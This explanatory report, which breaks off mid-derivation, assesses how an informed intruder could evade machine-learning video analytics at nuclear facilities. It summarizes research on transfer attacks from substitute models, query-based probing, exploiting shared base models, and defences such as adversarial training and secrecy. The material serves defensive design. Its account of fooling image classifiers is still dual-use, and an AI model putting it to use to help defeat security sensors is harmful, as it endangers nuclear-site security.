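# Protecting a nuclear facility's video analytics from an informed intruder

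## Video analytics and what an intruder might know about them

Video analytics are programs that detect and classify people, vehicles or events in camera images. Many now use machine learning, in which a model learns what a person or a truck looks like from a large set of example pictures instead of from rules written by an engineer. Nuclear power plants, fuel factories and research reactors use cameras along their fences and inside their buildings, and video analytics can alert a guard to a person at the fence while ignoring a fox.

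A learned model can also fail on images that a human would read easily, and someone who knows enough about the model may be able to cause such a failure on purpose. Anyone who designs, regulates or assesses protection therefore has to ask how much of the software's value depends on the intruder's ignorance of it. If much of it does, they also have to ask whether a site can preserve that value by keeping the model secret, training it on the site's own images, or hardening it (modifying it to resist deliberately misleading inputs).

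### Detection, delay and response

A physical protection system consists of the people, procedures and equipment that detect, delay and respond to an intruder. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes non-binding security guidance that many states have adopted in their own regulations. Its *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021) is a public reference for how the parts of such a system fit together.

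Detection starts when a sensor goes off, access control identifies an unauthorized person or a guard reports something odd. It ends only when someone has established that the cause is malicious. Delay comes mostly from barriers. Every barrier gives way eventually, but it slows the intruder and so gives guards or other forces more time to respond, interrupt the intruder and stop the act. Delay before detection doesn't help, because the response force has not yet set out. A missed detection at the outer fence therefore wastes all the delay between that fence and the next sensor that works. Designers guard against this with defence in depth, which puts several layers of protection around each target so that an intruder has to get past different kinds of measures one after another.

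Alarm assessment comes between the sensor and the response. Alarms and video images arrive at a central alarm station, where an operator works out whether an intruder or something harmless caused each alarm. If it was an intruder, the operator reports who is there, where they are and how many there are. The IAEA treats assessment as a task for trained people, supported by video, lighting and communications equipment.

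Video analytics can enter this chain at more than one point. They can act as a sensor. The IAEA describes video motion sensors that process the signal from closed-circuit cameras, with analysis hardware and software either at the camera or in the central alarm station. They can help with assessment, for instance by ranking simultaneous alarms or indicating that a moving object is a person and not an animal. They can also filter out nuisance alarms before they reach the operator. These are alarms caused by wind, wildlife, site staff or anything else unrelated to an intrusion.

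Filtering out nuisance alarms is appealing because an operator who has spent the night dismissing alarms set off by foxes will find it hard to take the next one seriously. A site can remove some of the causes or make its sensors less sensitive, but a less sensitive sensor may also miss a real intruder. Sandia National Laboratories (2025), a US government research centre, describes an algorithm called Deliberate Motion Analytics that combines data from off-the-shelf sensors. It is meant to improve detection and reduce nuisance alarms at the same time.

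### The probability of detection

Because detection needs both an alarm and a correct reading of it, the IAEA defines its probability as a product:

$$P_D = P_S \times P_A$$

$P_S$ is the probability that a sensor raises an alarm when an intruder is present, and $P_A$ is the probability that the operator correctly assesses that alarm. At a hypothetical site where $P_S$ is 0.90 and $P_A$ is 0.80, the probability of detection is 0.72. Out of 100 intrusions, the sensors would miss 10 and the operator would wrongly dismiss another 18.

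Suppose the same site installs a video filter in front of the operator. The filter passes 95% of the genuine alarms and removes most of the nuisance alarms, so the operators assess the remaining alarms better and $P_A$ rises to 0.90. Detection rises to 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.77, even though the filter discards some real alarms.

An intruder who can make the model miss them changes only the middle figure. If the filter passes half of the alarms that this intruder causes, the product falls to about 0.41, well below the 0.72 that the site had without the software. The break-even point is 0.72 divided by (0.90 × 0.90), or roughly 0.89. The operator of this site would therefore do better to switch the filter off unless it passes nearly nine in ten genuine alarms, whoever the intruder is.

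The effect of a failure depends a good deal on whether the software can suppress alarms from other sensors. If it can only add alarms, a complete failure leaves the site with what the other sensors provide. That is a much milder loss, as long as the site has not cut back those sensors or its patrols because of the new software.

The IAEA cautions that nobody can assign a fixed probability of detection to a sensor, whatever some manufacturers may claim. The probability of sensing varies with the installation, changes as the equipment ages and may depend significantly on the adversary's capabilities, so the agency recommends periodic performance tests. Knowledge of the model is surely one of those capabilities, so a probability measured with testers who walk up to the fence like ordinary trespassers does not apply to an intruder who has studied the software.

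### Terms for what an attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) intended to standardize the field's vocabulary, defines evasion as an attack on a model that is already trained and in use. The attacker alters an input so that the model assigns it to the wrong class, often so slightly that a human still recognizes it correctly. Interfering with training is called poisoning. For a perimeter camera, the input is the scene in front of it, and an outsider with no access to the site's network cannot alter the picture once the camera has taken it.

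The remark about human recognition is especially relevant to alarm stations. An operator who looks at the right screen at the right moment may well see an intruder the model has missed. But operators look where alarms direct them, so a model that filters alarms partly affects which screens they check.

In the same taxonomy, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and parameters (the numbers set by training). Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a very strong assumption, but justify it as a way to test a system, and any proposed defence, against the worst case. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system. A gray-box attacker falls anywhere in between, and might know a model's architecture but not its parameters.

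An attacker with query access can submit inputs to the model and receive its predictions, sometimes with a confidence score. NIST gives the example of a model that a cloud provider hosts for its customers. Query access is a capability rather than a kind of knowledge, since an attacker can have it and still know nothing about how the model was built or trained.

Transfer is the tendency of an input that misleads one model to mislead another. Several studies that Vassilev and colleagues review attribute it to different models learning overlapping boundaries between classes. For a site operator, this is the most awkward of the four terms because it makes secrecy less protective. A model that no outsider has seen may still share its errors with models anyone can study. How often that happens has to be measured, and it depends on how much the models have in common.

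### Query access at a physical site

Much of the alarm about evasion comes from online services, where conditions suit the attacker. Strangers can submit inputs from far away, each input returns a label or a score, and a failed attempt has few consequences. Vassilev and colleagues mention an identity-verification service that counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020.

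A person outside a nuclear site cannot see the model's labels or scores, which go to the central alarm station. They can at most watch how the guards behave, which also depends on other sensors, an operator's judgement and the site's standing procedures. The lack of a visible reaction is equally consistent with a missed detection and with an operator following the person on a screen. Random patrols, which the IAEA suggests as a deterrent, further weaken the link between alarms and visible activity.

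People who make such attempts also risk being detected. At the hypothetical site above, with its filter working normally, someone who entered the detection zone three times would escape detection every time with a probability of about 0.23³, or roughly one in a hundred. This estimate is somewhat too favorable to the defender because it assumes that the three attempts are independent, whereas a real gap in coverage would still be there the next day. It also leaves out anyone who only watches from beyond the range of the sensors. However, cameras record, so staff who review the video may later find an approach that nobody noticed at the time.

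The physical setting therefore makes it much harder for an outsider to query the installed system, but it does not protect against someone who has a copy of the same product or an employee who can see the alarm screens.

### Five categories of exposure

Knowledge about a site's analytics can reach an intruder in more than one way, and for a defender five categories are enough to plan with:

- Commercial availability means that the software, or a close relative of it, is on general sale, so that people other than the operator can become familiar with it.
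- Supplier documents are the manuals, tender papers and publicity in which a vendor or contractor describes its product and perhaps its customers.
- Leaked configurations are settings or model files from the site's own installation that have left the control of the operator or its contractors.
- Insiders are people with authorized access who could misuse it or help someone else to do so.
- Outside observation covers whatever a person can see of the equipment and the guards from beyond the boundary.

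Sources of knowledge about a video analytics system differ in how close they bring an intruder to white-box access. Leaks and insiders can bring an intruder closest, because the installed model's parameters and settings exist only inside the organization and its supply chain. Supplier documents usually give gray-box knowledge at most, and outside observation gives less. Commercial availability is harder to rank because it lets an intruder become familiar with the product but not with the site's version of it. The usefulness of that familiarity depends on how well attacks transfer between the two versions.

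Of the categories, operators control configurations most directly, because they decide who holds the files and which networks they sit on. The IAEA treats software as a possible form of sensitive information and wants operators to have policies for protecting such information before anyone starts designing a protection system. Operators have only partial control over insiders. Trustworthiness programmes reduce the risk, but the IAEA warns that an insider may give information away unwittingly and that the operator may never find out.

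An operator influences supplier documents mainly through its contracts. In the Idaho National Laboratory report *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data*, Eggers and Sample (2020) recommend including security requirements for vendors in procurement. They also observe that owners, vendors and regulators are often unaware of how much sensitive information about them is already public. An operator that finds such material should remove it where it can and assume that an adversary may already have collected it.

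An operator can limit outside observation but not prevent it entirely, and it may not want to, because a well-lit and visibly guarded boundary deters people. If it buys a product on general sale, it cannot control who else can buy it. A defender can therefore work to stop intruders from learning about the system through its configurations and insiders, and can limit what they learn from documents and observation, but should assume from the start that they can buy the product.

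### Public evidence on nuclear sites

Very little of the published evidence directly concerns nuclear sites. Eggers and Sample, writing in December 2020 for the US National Nuclear Security Administration, called the use of AI in nuclear security "currently limited". They discussed undetected entry after an attack on an AI-based protection system as a possibility but cited no actual case. They also found no study that ranked the risk of attacks on AI systems. They judged that such attacks were already possible, though much less likely than simpler cyber or physical ones, and would probably become more frequent in three to ten years, a period that began at the end of 2023.

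In a 2022 Sandia position paper, *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, Wendt similarly saw "still little evidence of open attacks" exploiting most of the weaknesses that researchers had described, but expected them to become common soon. There are now documented cases. Vassilev and colleagues list real-world examples of evasion from face recognition for identity checks, the detection of fraudulent web pages and the classification of malicious software, though some of these are demonstrations by researchers rather than attacks, and none took place at a nuclear site.

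In *Growing AI Adoption Risks Nuke Plant Cyberattacks*, a report by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, an IAEA official confirms that hackers have broken into nuclear power plants. The case it describes, at Kudankulam in India in 2019, affected the plant's administrative network but not its operational control systems. Such an intrusion might expose documents or configurations, but it is not an example of a model failing to detect a person in front of a camera.

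Methods for examining such models at nuclear facilities are still being developed. According to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*, the IAEA has started a research project, partly to develop ways to identify vulnerabilities in AI applications and protect against them. In *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies*, a January 2026 report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Lackner and Zarka advise highly digitalized facilities to put reliability and resilience ahead of "the unrealistic goal of preventing every attack".

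A limited search of public sources found no confirmed case of model evasion at a nuclear site. Cases may still have occurred, since operators have good reasons not to publish them and a successful evasion might not trigger an alarm. The IAEA similarly notes that the absence of a challenge from an adversary does not prove that a protection system deterred anyone. The lack of confirmed cases therefore can't be used to estimate how likely evasion is, and evidence about its effects has to come from experiments on models in other settings.

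## Experiments on secret, hardened and site-trained models

Most experiments on what an attacker gains from knowing about the model use image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. Hundreds of trained classifiers are public, and the standard picture collections come with correct labels, so researchers can repeat the same test on many models. None of the experiments described here used a camera at a guarded site, but they allow a direct comparison between keeping a model secret and hardening it.

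### Nine attacks on 181 classifiers

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine published attacks against 163 classifiers. The simulated attacker had no access to the target classifier, even to send it trial inputs. Instead, the attacker prepared misleading images with a different model, called a substitute, and relied on those images also fooling the target, an effect known as transfer. Another 18 models served as substitutes.

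Some of the target models were trained on CIFAR-10 to sort pictures 32 pixels square into 10 classes, and the rest were trained on ImageNet to sort ordinary photographs into 1,000 classes. The misleading images had to look unchanged to a person, so each colour value of a pixel could change by at most 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

About half of the targets (83 of 163) were hardened. The usual way to harden a classifier is adversarial training, in which developers add misleading images to the training data with their correct labels. Hardened models make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, so the table gives only the error that the attacks add, as a mean over the nine attacks in percentage points. Fenaux and colleagues tried three hardened substitutes for each collection, and "up to" marks the highest of the three means.

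| Target | Substitute | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhardened | Unhardened | 71.43 | 33.21 |
| Unhardened | Hardened | up to 22.23 | up to 8.16 |
| Hardened | Unhardened | 2.54 | 1.70 |
| Hardened | Hardened | up to 9.00 | up to 4.38 |

On average, the attacks raised the error rate of an unhardened CIFAR-10 classifier from 6% to 77%. They raised a hardened classifier's error rate from 12% to about 21%, even when the attacker also used a hardened substitute model.

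Averages somewhat understate the threat, because a capable attacker would choose the best attack. Against hardened targets, the most damaging combination of attack and substitute added 17.19 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.15 on ImageNet. Against unhardened CIFAR-10 targets, the most damaging combination left fewer than 2% of pictures correctly classified.

Fenaux and colleagues also found that earlier evaluations made hardened models look safer than they are. Those evaluations built attacks only on unhardened substitutes, and such attacks transfer poorly to hardened targets. On CIFAR-10, the worst result against hardened targets was 3.73 times as bad once the attacker could use a hardened substitute. A supplier's claim that its model resists transferred attacks therefore means little unless the supplier also says which substitutes it used.

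### How much hardening and secrecy each contribute

In this experiment, the attacker had no access to any target's parameters or outputs, which is the kind of secrecy that matters to a site operator. The unhardened targets still failed. Hardening reduced the mean added error by about 62 points on CIFAR-10 and 29 on ImageNet.

A defender can still keep secret whether its model is hardened. An attacker who wrongly assumes that it isn't may choose an unhardened substitute, and the error added by the attack then falls from 9.00 to 2.54 points on CIFAR-10 and from 4.38 to 1.70 on ImageNet. These gains of roughly 6 and 3 points are about a tenth of what hardening achieved. Fenaux and colleagues give them more weight than their size seems to warrant, arguing, partly from a game they built on these results, that a defender does better to conceal whether its model is hardened. A defender can follow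 this advice by hardening its model and not disclosing that it has done so.

The hardened and unhardened groups contain different designs, so hardening may not explain the whole difference between them. The added error also excludes the higher error that the hardened models start with. Comparing total error instead reduces the advantage of hardening on ImageNet from 29 points to about 25. Correcting for either problem would not come close to reversing the result.

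A second set of experiments had similar results. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tested secret classifiers against 264 combinations of a public substitute model and an attack, and recorded the worst outcome for each classifier. In the worst case, an unhardened classifier's accuracy fell to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes), so withholding its parameters gave no protection.

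Secrecy helps a hardened model more than an unhardened one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 186 hardened classifiers from the same public collection that Fenaux and colleagues drew on. Under attacks with full access to the model, mean accuracy was 53.44% on CIFAR-10 and 46.69% on ImageNet. Under the most damaging transferred attacks in the Fenaux experiment, hardened models averaged about 71% and 64%. The two samples overlap but are not identical, so the difference of roughly 17 points on each dataset is only an estimate of how much a leak of the parameters would reduce accuracy under attack. The difference is large enough to justify guarding a hardened system's model files, and it suggests that a leak would weaken the system without making it useless.

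### A defence that works only while the model is secret

Adversarial training normally prepares a model for an attacker who knows everything about it. Sitawarin and colleagues consider this attacker unrealistic for many applications, and they consider the resulting loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs too high. They designed PubDef for a weaker attacker, who can download public models and use known attacks but can't see the target model's parameters, train a new model or send the target many queries.

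The method trains the secret model on images made to mislead three or four public models. The public models must have been trained differently by their developers, and adding more of them helped little. The resulting classifiers scored only 1.7 to 7.6 points lower against the other 260 or so combinations than against the attacks used in training.

On CIFAR-10, a PubDef model correctly classified 96.1% of ordinary pictures and 88.6% under the worst transferred attack. An unhardened model scored 96.3% on ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, PubDef scored 78.6% on ordinary pictures and 63.0% under the worst transferred attack. The best conventionally hardened ImageNet model of the same design scored 63.0% on ordinary pictures and 36.2% under attack, so PubDef is much more accurate in both cases as long as the model stays secret.

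A PubDef model's accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker had its parameters. Query access was nearly as damaging. After 1,000 queries per picture, a PubDef model on CIFAR-10 was right 8.8% of the time, compared with 67.3% for a conventionally hardened model. Adding a separate defence that uses random noise raised PubDef's accuracy under this attack to 79.8%, but lowered its accuracy without an attack to 88.9%.

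Sitawarin and colleagues restrict PubDef to models whose parameters can stay secret, and they warn that a dedicated and well-financed attacker could probably train a private substitute model and use it to get around the defense. Most businesses are unlikely to face such an attacker, but a nuclear operator has to plan for intruders with money, patience and possibly an insider, so relying on PubDef alone is risky. An operator using PubDef should have a replacement model ready, because a leak of the parameters would remove the protection all at once and without any visible sign.

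### Defences that recognize repeated queries

An attacker who can query a model usually needs many attempts, and the inputs tend to be similar. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that a defender keep a history of queries and look for sequences that seem meant to produce a misleading input. Most earlier defences judged each input on its own.

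*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes how stateful defences usually work. The system reduces each incoming picture to a compact description and compares it with the stored descriptions of earlier ones. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the query or blocks the account. One such defence, Blacklight, reduced the success of leading query attacks to as low as 0%. Another forced attackers to open as many as 65 accounts to copy a model through its answers. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), such defences can mistake harmless queries for an attack and may fail against attackers who adapt to them.

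Defences that look for similar inputs and block the account sending them suit only some of the places where a site's model is exposed to attack. A fixed camera on a fence produces thousands of nearly identical pictures every hour, so similarity is no sign of an attack there, and there is no account to block. These defences are better suited to a supplier that offers the model to registered customers as an online service or demonstration. An operator that buys a product on general sale could ask whether the supplier monitors such access, since queries to the supplier's version may reveal weaknesses that the site's version shares.

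### Weaknesses inherited from a shared base model

Organizations usually fine-tune a large public image model, called the base, on their own pictures rather than train one from scratch. The resulting parameters are unique to the site, so an operator might reasonably hope that knowing the public base would not help an intruder much.

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, tested classifiers built on 11 public base models for six recognition tasks. The attacker knew the base model's training method and training images but not the finished classifier's task, so the misleading images exploited only the base model.

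That was enough to cut the undefended classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10, the dataset used to train all 11 base models, from 93.34% to 22.41%, averaged over those models. On traffic signs, which are unrelated to the base models' training pictures, average accuracy fell from 79.18% to 17.22%. It fell less on a collection of animal photographs, from 88.52% to 54.22%.

A network processes an image in layers, and the early layers extract simple features useful for almost any task. Fine-tuning mostly adjusts the later layers and changes the early ones little, so an input that disturbs the early layers of the base model also disturbs those of models fine-tuned from it. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) describes earlier attacks that relied on this stability and still worked after fine-tuning.

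The same work proposes a remedy called Gen-AF, which combines fine-tuning with adversarial training and changes the base model only slightly to preserve what it has learned. Lei and colleagues report that Gen-AF raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. That 13-point loss is a serious drawback for a system that will nearly always be watching animals and maintenance staff.

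Lei and colleagues try to avoid this drawback by combining three networks. They harden two public base models of different origin during fine-tuning, and train the third network locally on ordinary pictures only. The combination weights each network's answer by that network's confidence in it. Its accuracy on traffic signs was 94.51% on ordinary pictures and 74.93% under attack, and on CIFAR-10 it was 93.57% and 78.27%.

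The title's "zero-sacrifice" claim needs some qualification. The large gains in ordinary accuracy came on tasks where the undefended classifiers were weak. On CIFAR-10, where they were already good, the gain was 0.23 points, and on some individual base models the defence lowered accuracy by up to 3.83 points. The attacker in these tests knew only one of the public bases, and one who knew all three networks would be harder to stop. Even so, losing about 15 to 20 points of accuracy under attack is far better than losing 60 or 70.

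A site's own images seem to be valuable for hardening, even though fine-tuning on them does not by itself deny an intruder useful knowledge. When Lei and colleagues hardened the public networks on CIFAR-10 pictures and then used them for traffic signs, accuracy under attack was 55.00%, compared with 74.93% when the hardening used traffic signs.

Training a model from scratch removes the shared base, but it does not guarantee that the model's errors will be independent of those of public models. The experiments by Fenaux and by Sitawarin included targets and substitutes with quite different designs from different research groups, and attacks still transferred between them. These models shared their training pictures, or at least their task. Neither experiment tested a model trained from scratch on pictures that nobody outside the organization had seen. Such a model might share fewer errors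 with public ones, but an operator would have to measure this before relying on it.

### The costs of fine-tuning, training from scratch and hardening

Suppliers may call a model "custom" if they have fine-tuned it, trained it from scratch or hardened it, so an operator should ask which of these it has paid for.

Fine-tuning needs the least data. A few thousand labelled pictures from the site's own cameras may be enough, because the base model has already learned general features. Fine-tuning also usually improves ordinary accuracy. In Lei and colleagues' tests on animal photographs, leaving out the locally trained network lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.66% to 84.51%. Fine-tuning has a modest effect on security, for the reasons given above.

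Training from scratch needs far more data. The ImageNet training set, for example, contains about 1.28 million labelled photographs. A nuclear site has plenty of video of its empty fence but very few pictures of intruders, and staged ones show the same few colleagues in the same clothes. A model trained on too little data will also perform worse in ordinary use. If a site can do either, its money is probably better spent on hardening a good base model than on replacing it.

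The main drawbacks of hardening are longer computing time and lower accuracy on ordinary images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 ways of hardening a model during fine-tuning when training data are scarce, as they usually are at a single site. Each training picture requires about 10 extra rounds of computation, so hardened fine-tuning takes about 10 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) gives a similar figure and tests a shortcut that takes a quarter of the time. On average, the shortcut lost 0.39 points of accuracy under weaker attacks and 1.39 under stronger ones. Computing time is therefore a minor obstacle for a model small enough to run in a camera.

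The choice of base model matters more. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* found that a base model its developers had already hardened clearly performed best when computing resources were limited. With more resources, ordinary base models trained on large labelled collections often did best. Adjusting the whole network generally worked better than adjusting only its last layer.

The evidence for a hardened base network is stronger for object detectors, which locate people and vehicles in a picture and are closer to what a site uses. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023), which names video surveillance as one application, reports that earlier hardening methods for detectors gave a "false sense of security" and that starting from a hardened base network was essential.

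Bunzel compared each hardened classifier with an unhardened one of the same or a related design. Hardening reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by a mean of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.52 on ImageNet and 17.47 on CIFAR-100. These averages include some old and poor models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is right on 93.6% of ordinary pictures, 5.9 points below the best unhardened model, and on 75.28% when the attacker has full access to the model. Site analytics need to distinguish only a few classes, such as people, vehicles and animals, so the loss may be nearer the CIFAR-10 figure than the CIFAR-100 figure, but this is a guess because the datasets differ in more than the number of classes.

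Combining several networks can reduce the loss. *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) combines nine networks, some hardened and some not, and reports more than 90% ordinary accuracy and better resistance than earlier combinations of this type. The computing needed to analyse each picture grows roughly in proportion to the number of networks. A server in the central alarm station can handle this, but it may be too much for a processor inside a camera.

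A limited search found no published figures for the cost of maintaining such models at a site, but some of the work is predictable. New cameras, new lighting or a new building in the background can require retraining. Ordinary retraining can undo hardening, so the operator has to harden and test the model again each time. A fine-tuned model also has to be retrained, hardened and tested whenever the supplier replaces the base model. A model trained from scratch does not depend on the supplier's schedule, but it receives none of the supplier's improvements, and the site needs people who still understand it years later.

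The hypothetical site, whose video filter passed 95% of genuine alarms, shows how these costs might play out. Suppose that hardening has the same effect on this filter as on the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Fenaux and colleagues. It would pass about 89% of genuine alarms in ordinary use and 80% when an informed intruder misleads it, while an unhardened filter would pass 24% of that intruder's alarms. The detection probabilities are then:

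| | Ordinary intruder | Informed intruder |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Unhardened filter | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Hardened filter | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The hardened filter is the better of the two if more than about one intruder in ten is informed, but it is never better than having no filter. Real numbers would differ, and the calculation counts the work a filter saves operators only insofar as it helps them assess alarms better. But if hardening makes the filter this much worse against uninformed intruders, the site may do better to let the software rank alarms or add new ones, but not discard any.

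### From still pictures to video at a real site

These experiments altered stored pixels, which an outsider cannot do, so their error rates may exaggerate what an intruder could achieve at a fence. They may also exaggerate the protection that hardening gives, because the hardened models learned to resist small changes to pixel values and a person can change a scene in larger ways. Sitawarin and colleagues list this among the limits of their defence. The ranking of secrecy and hardening probably applies to a real site better than the percentages do.

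A site would also count errors differently. The experiments with classifiers treated any wrong label as a success for the attacker, but a site loses little if its software mistakes a van for a lorry, since both should raise an alarm. The serious failure is to classify a person as an animal or not report them at all, and overall accuracy does not show how often that happens.

Video gives the software several chances to detect a person, but neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so whatever causes a miss in one frame will often cause a miss in the next. If a model misses a person in 70% of single frames, its chance of missing that person in all of 10 frames could be anywhere from about 3%, if errors in different frames are independent, to 70%, if the model misses the person in either all the frames or none. Still-image experiments cannot narrow this range. They also leave out tracking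 software, which links detections over time and may recover a missed person or drop one the model had found.

Weather and equipment are a further difficulty. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tested its models on artificial snow, blur, noise, brightness changes and compression as well as on deliberate attacks, but notes that a gap remains between these tests and real conditions. Earlier work found only a weak relationship between resistance to artificial disturbances and resistance to natural ones, although later work found a stronger relationship when the tests covered many kinds of disturbance. A dirty lens on a foggy night combines several kinds, and only tests at the site can establish how a particular model performs in such conditions.

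The published accuracy figures are also a poor guide to nuisance alarms. Standard image datasets contain similar numbers of examples of each class, whereas almost everything that moves near a nuclear site's fence is harmless. If the cameras record 5,000 harmless movements a day and a hardened model mistakes an additional 1% of them for people, the operators receive 50 more alarms a day, which could offset some of the hoped-for improvement in detection.

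## Formal models of secrecy and independent sensors

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs (1883), in *La Cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use by telegraph for years. The best known, which most cryptographers still accept, is that the system must not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The safety of a message then depends on the key alone, which the correspondents should be able to memorize and change whenever they like.

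Kerckhoffs used "secret" to mean the material parts of a system, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines. He objected to keeping them secret because an army that issued secret equipment to many units could lose it in any engagement, even if no clerk ever took a bribe. He also recalled a Spaniard who stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake two towns. Kerckhoffs wanted the army to accept only methods that it could teach openly in its schools and that neighbouring countries were free to copy.

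Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, extends the idea to security systems in general. Every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. He also gives the mathematician Claude Shannon's shorter version, "the enemy knows the system". A site operator who follows this advice assumes that the intruder knows which cameras and software the site uses and roughly how they work, then checks what would still stop the intruder.

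### What secrecy can still add

The principle does not require anyone to publish everything. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that a well-built system may be harder to attack if its owner also hides how it works, because attackers must first work that out. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, which they consider risky and a source of false confidence. A commentary from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, describes the benefit as an increase in the opponent's "work factor", meaning the effort a successful attack requires. Its author accepts some of the blame for spreading the slogan "no security through obscurity".

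The size of that benefit depends on how easily an attacker can learn. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) argues that secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well once attackers can probe a defence repeatedly and learn from each attempt. Hackers can do this with firewalls and mass-market software. *Security by Obscurity*, a commentary from CITP at Princeton University, summarises Swire's argument as saying that secrecy makes more sense when probing is impossible, expensive or pointless.

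Under Swire's distinction, secrecy about a site's settings, camera coverage and alarm thresholds is worth more than secrecy about the video analytics product's basic design, because an outsider can hardly probe the installed system but may be able to buy the product. The IAEA says only that confidentiality "might deter" adversaries by denying them information they need.

Secrecy may also stop only unsophisticated attackers. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) gives the example of copy protection that relies on a hidden key. Sophisticated attackers find the key easily, but most attackers are not sophisticated, so the protection may be good enough for a software publisher. A nuclear site, however, has to plan for sophisticated attackers even if they are few.

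### How secrecy affects who finds a flaw first

Hiding a design also increases the effort honest researchers need to find flaws. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models this effect mathematically as a game in which each hacker chooses one system to search for flaws. Honest hackers report what they find so that the owner can fix it, while malicious hackers exploit it or sell it. Both groups are equally skilled, and each hacker's chance of being the first to find a flaw depends on their skill relative to everyone else searching the same system. Hackers incur a cost to examine a closed system but not an open one.

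The result holds because malicious hackers usually gain more from a flaw than honest ones do, so they are more willing to make the effort to examine a closed system. If a fifth of all hackers are malicious, then in equilibrium, when no hacker could do better by choosing differently, malicious hackers win more than a fifth of the value at stake in closed systems and less than a fifth in open ones. If there are enough hackers, and the rewards vary in a way that meets a further condition, a malicious hacker is also more likely to be the first to find a flaw in any closed system than in any open one. The number of hackers need not be large, because if five on average examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 0.7%.

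This argument applies poorly to a nuclear site's own configuration. No operator would invite well-meaning outsiders to examine it, so keeping it secret excludes few people who would have helped. The formal model also leaves out what happens after someone finds a flaw. An ordinary software bug may need only a small correction, but a weakness in a trained model may require retraining and may remain afterward.

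The argument is stronger for a commercial product with many customers. Park and Park count a promise not to sue good-faith researchers, or payment for their reports, as openness, and a supplier can offer both without revealing anything about the sites that use its product. An operator could reasonably prefer such a supplier while keeping its own settings confidential. The case is slightly weakened by the proof's requirement that at least some honest hackers can examine open systems at no cost. Park and Park expect the conclusion to hold in practice without that condition but have not proved it in general.

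### A trained model has no short key

A 128-bit cryptographic key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In a sound cipher, a key with even one wrong bit reveals nothing about the message. If the key leaks, its owner can generate another in less than a second, and the stolen key will not decrypt messages encrypted with the new one.

The closest equivalent in video analytics is the model's parameters, but they have none of these advantages. There may be millions of them, stored in every camera or server that runs the model and perhaps on a contractor's computers as well. Replacing them means training and testing a new model. If the new model starts from the same public base and learns from the same pictures, it will probably share many of the old one's errors, so an intruder who studied the old model still knows something useful.

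An intruder doesn't need the exact parameters either. In the transfer experiments described earlier, attackers fooled unhardened classifiers with images prepared on other models, which in cryptographic terms amounts to succeeding with the wrong key.

A trained model is more like the code dictionary, which Kerckhoffs wanted the army to give up because too many people had to hold it. He considered the ability to change keys essential but called it a misleading advantage, because an army could not count on changing them throughout a long campaign. Replacing the model often would not have reassured him, since retraining a model is much harder than changing a key.

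No one has built an image model that stays accurate when the attacker knows everything about it. The hardened classifiers in Bunzel's collection misclassified about half of their pictures under attacks with full access. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore too strict a test for the model alone, but a site can still apply it to the whole protection system by ensuring that the other measures would be adequate if the model became known.

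Some of a site's secrets behave like cryptographic keys. The time of tonight's patrol, for example, is a small piece of information that is easy to change. If the site picks each night's time at random, an intruder who learns tonight's cannot use it to predict tomorrow's. A defender could also choose at random between two video analytics models and keep the choice secret.

### A game with one secret

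Fenaux and colleagues used their transfer experiment to analyse such a choice. The defender runs either a hardened or an unhardened model. The attacker cannot see which, and chooses between a hardened and an unhardened substitute model. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the defender's model gets wrong under one attack on ImageNet classifiers, which the attacker wants to maximise and the defender wants to minimise.

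| Attacker's substitute | Defender unhardened | Defender hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Unhardened | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Hardened | 34.84 | 36.41 |

The attacker does better when the two sides' choices match, and the defender when they differ. Either side can exploit a predictable opponent, so the best policy for each is to choose at random with the right probabilities.

Let *q* be the probability that the defender runs the unhardened model. An attacker with an unhardened substitute can then expect an error rate of

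$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 30.01 + 28.15q$$

and an attacker with a hardened substitute can expect

$$34.84q + 36.41(1-q) = 36.41 - 1.57q$$

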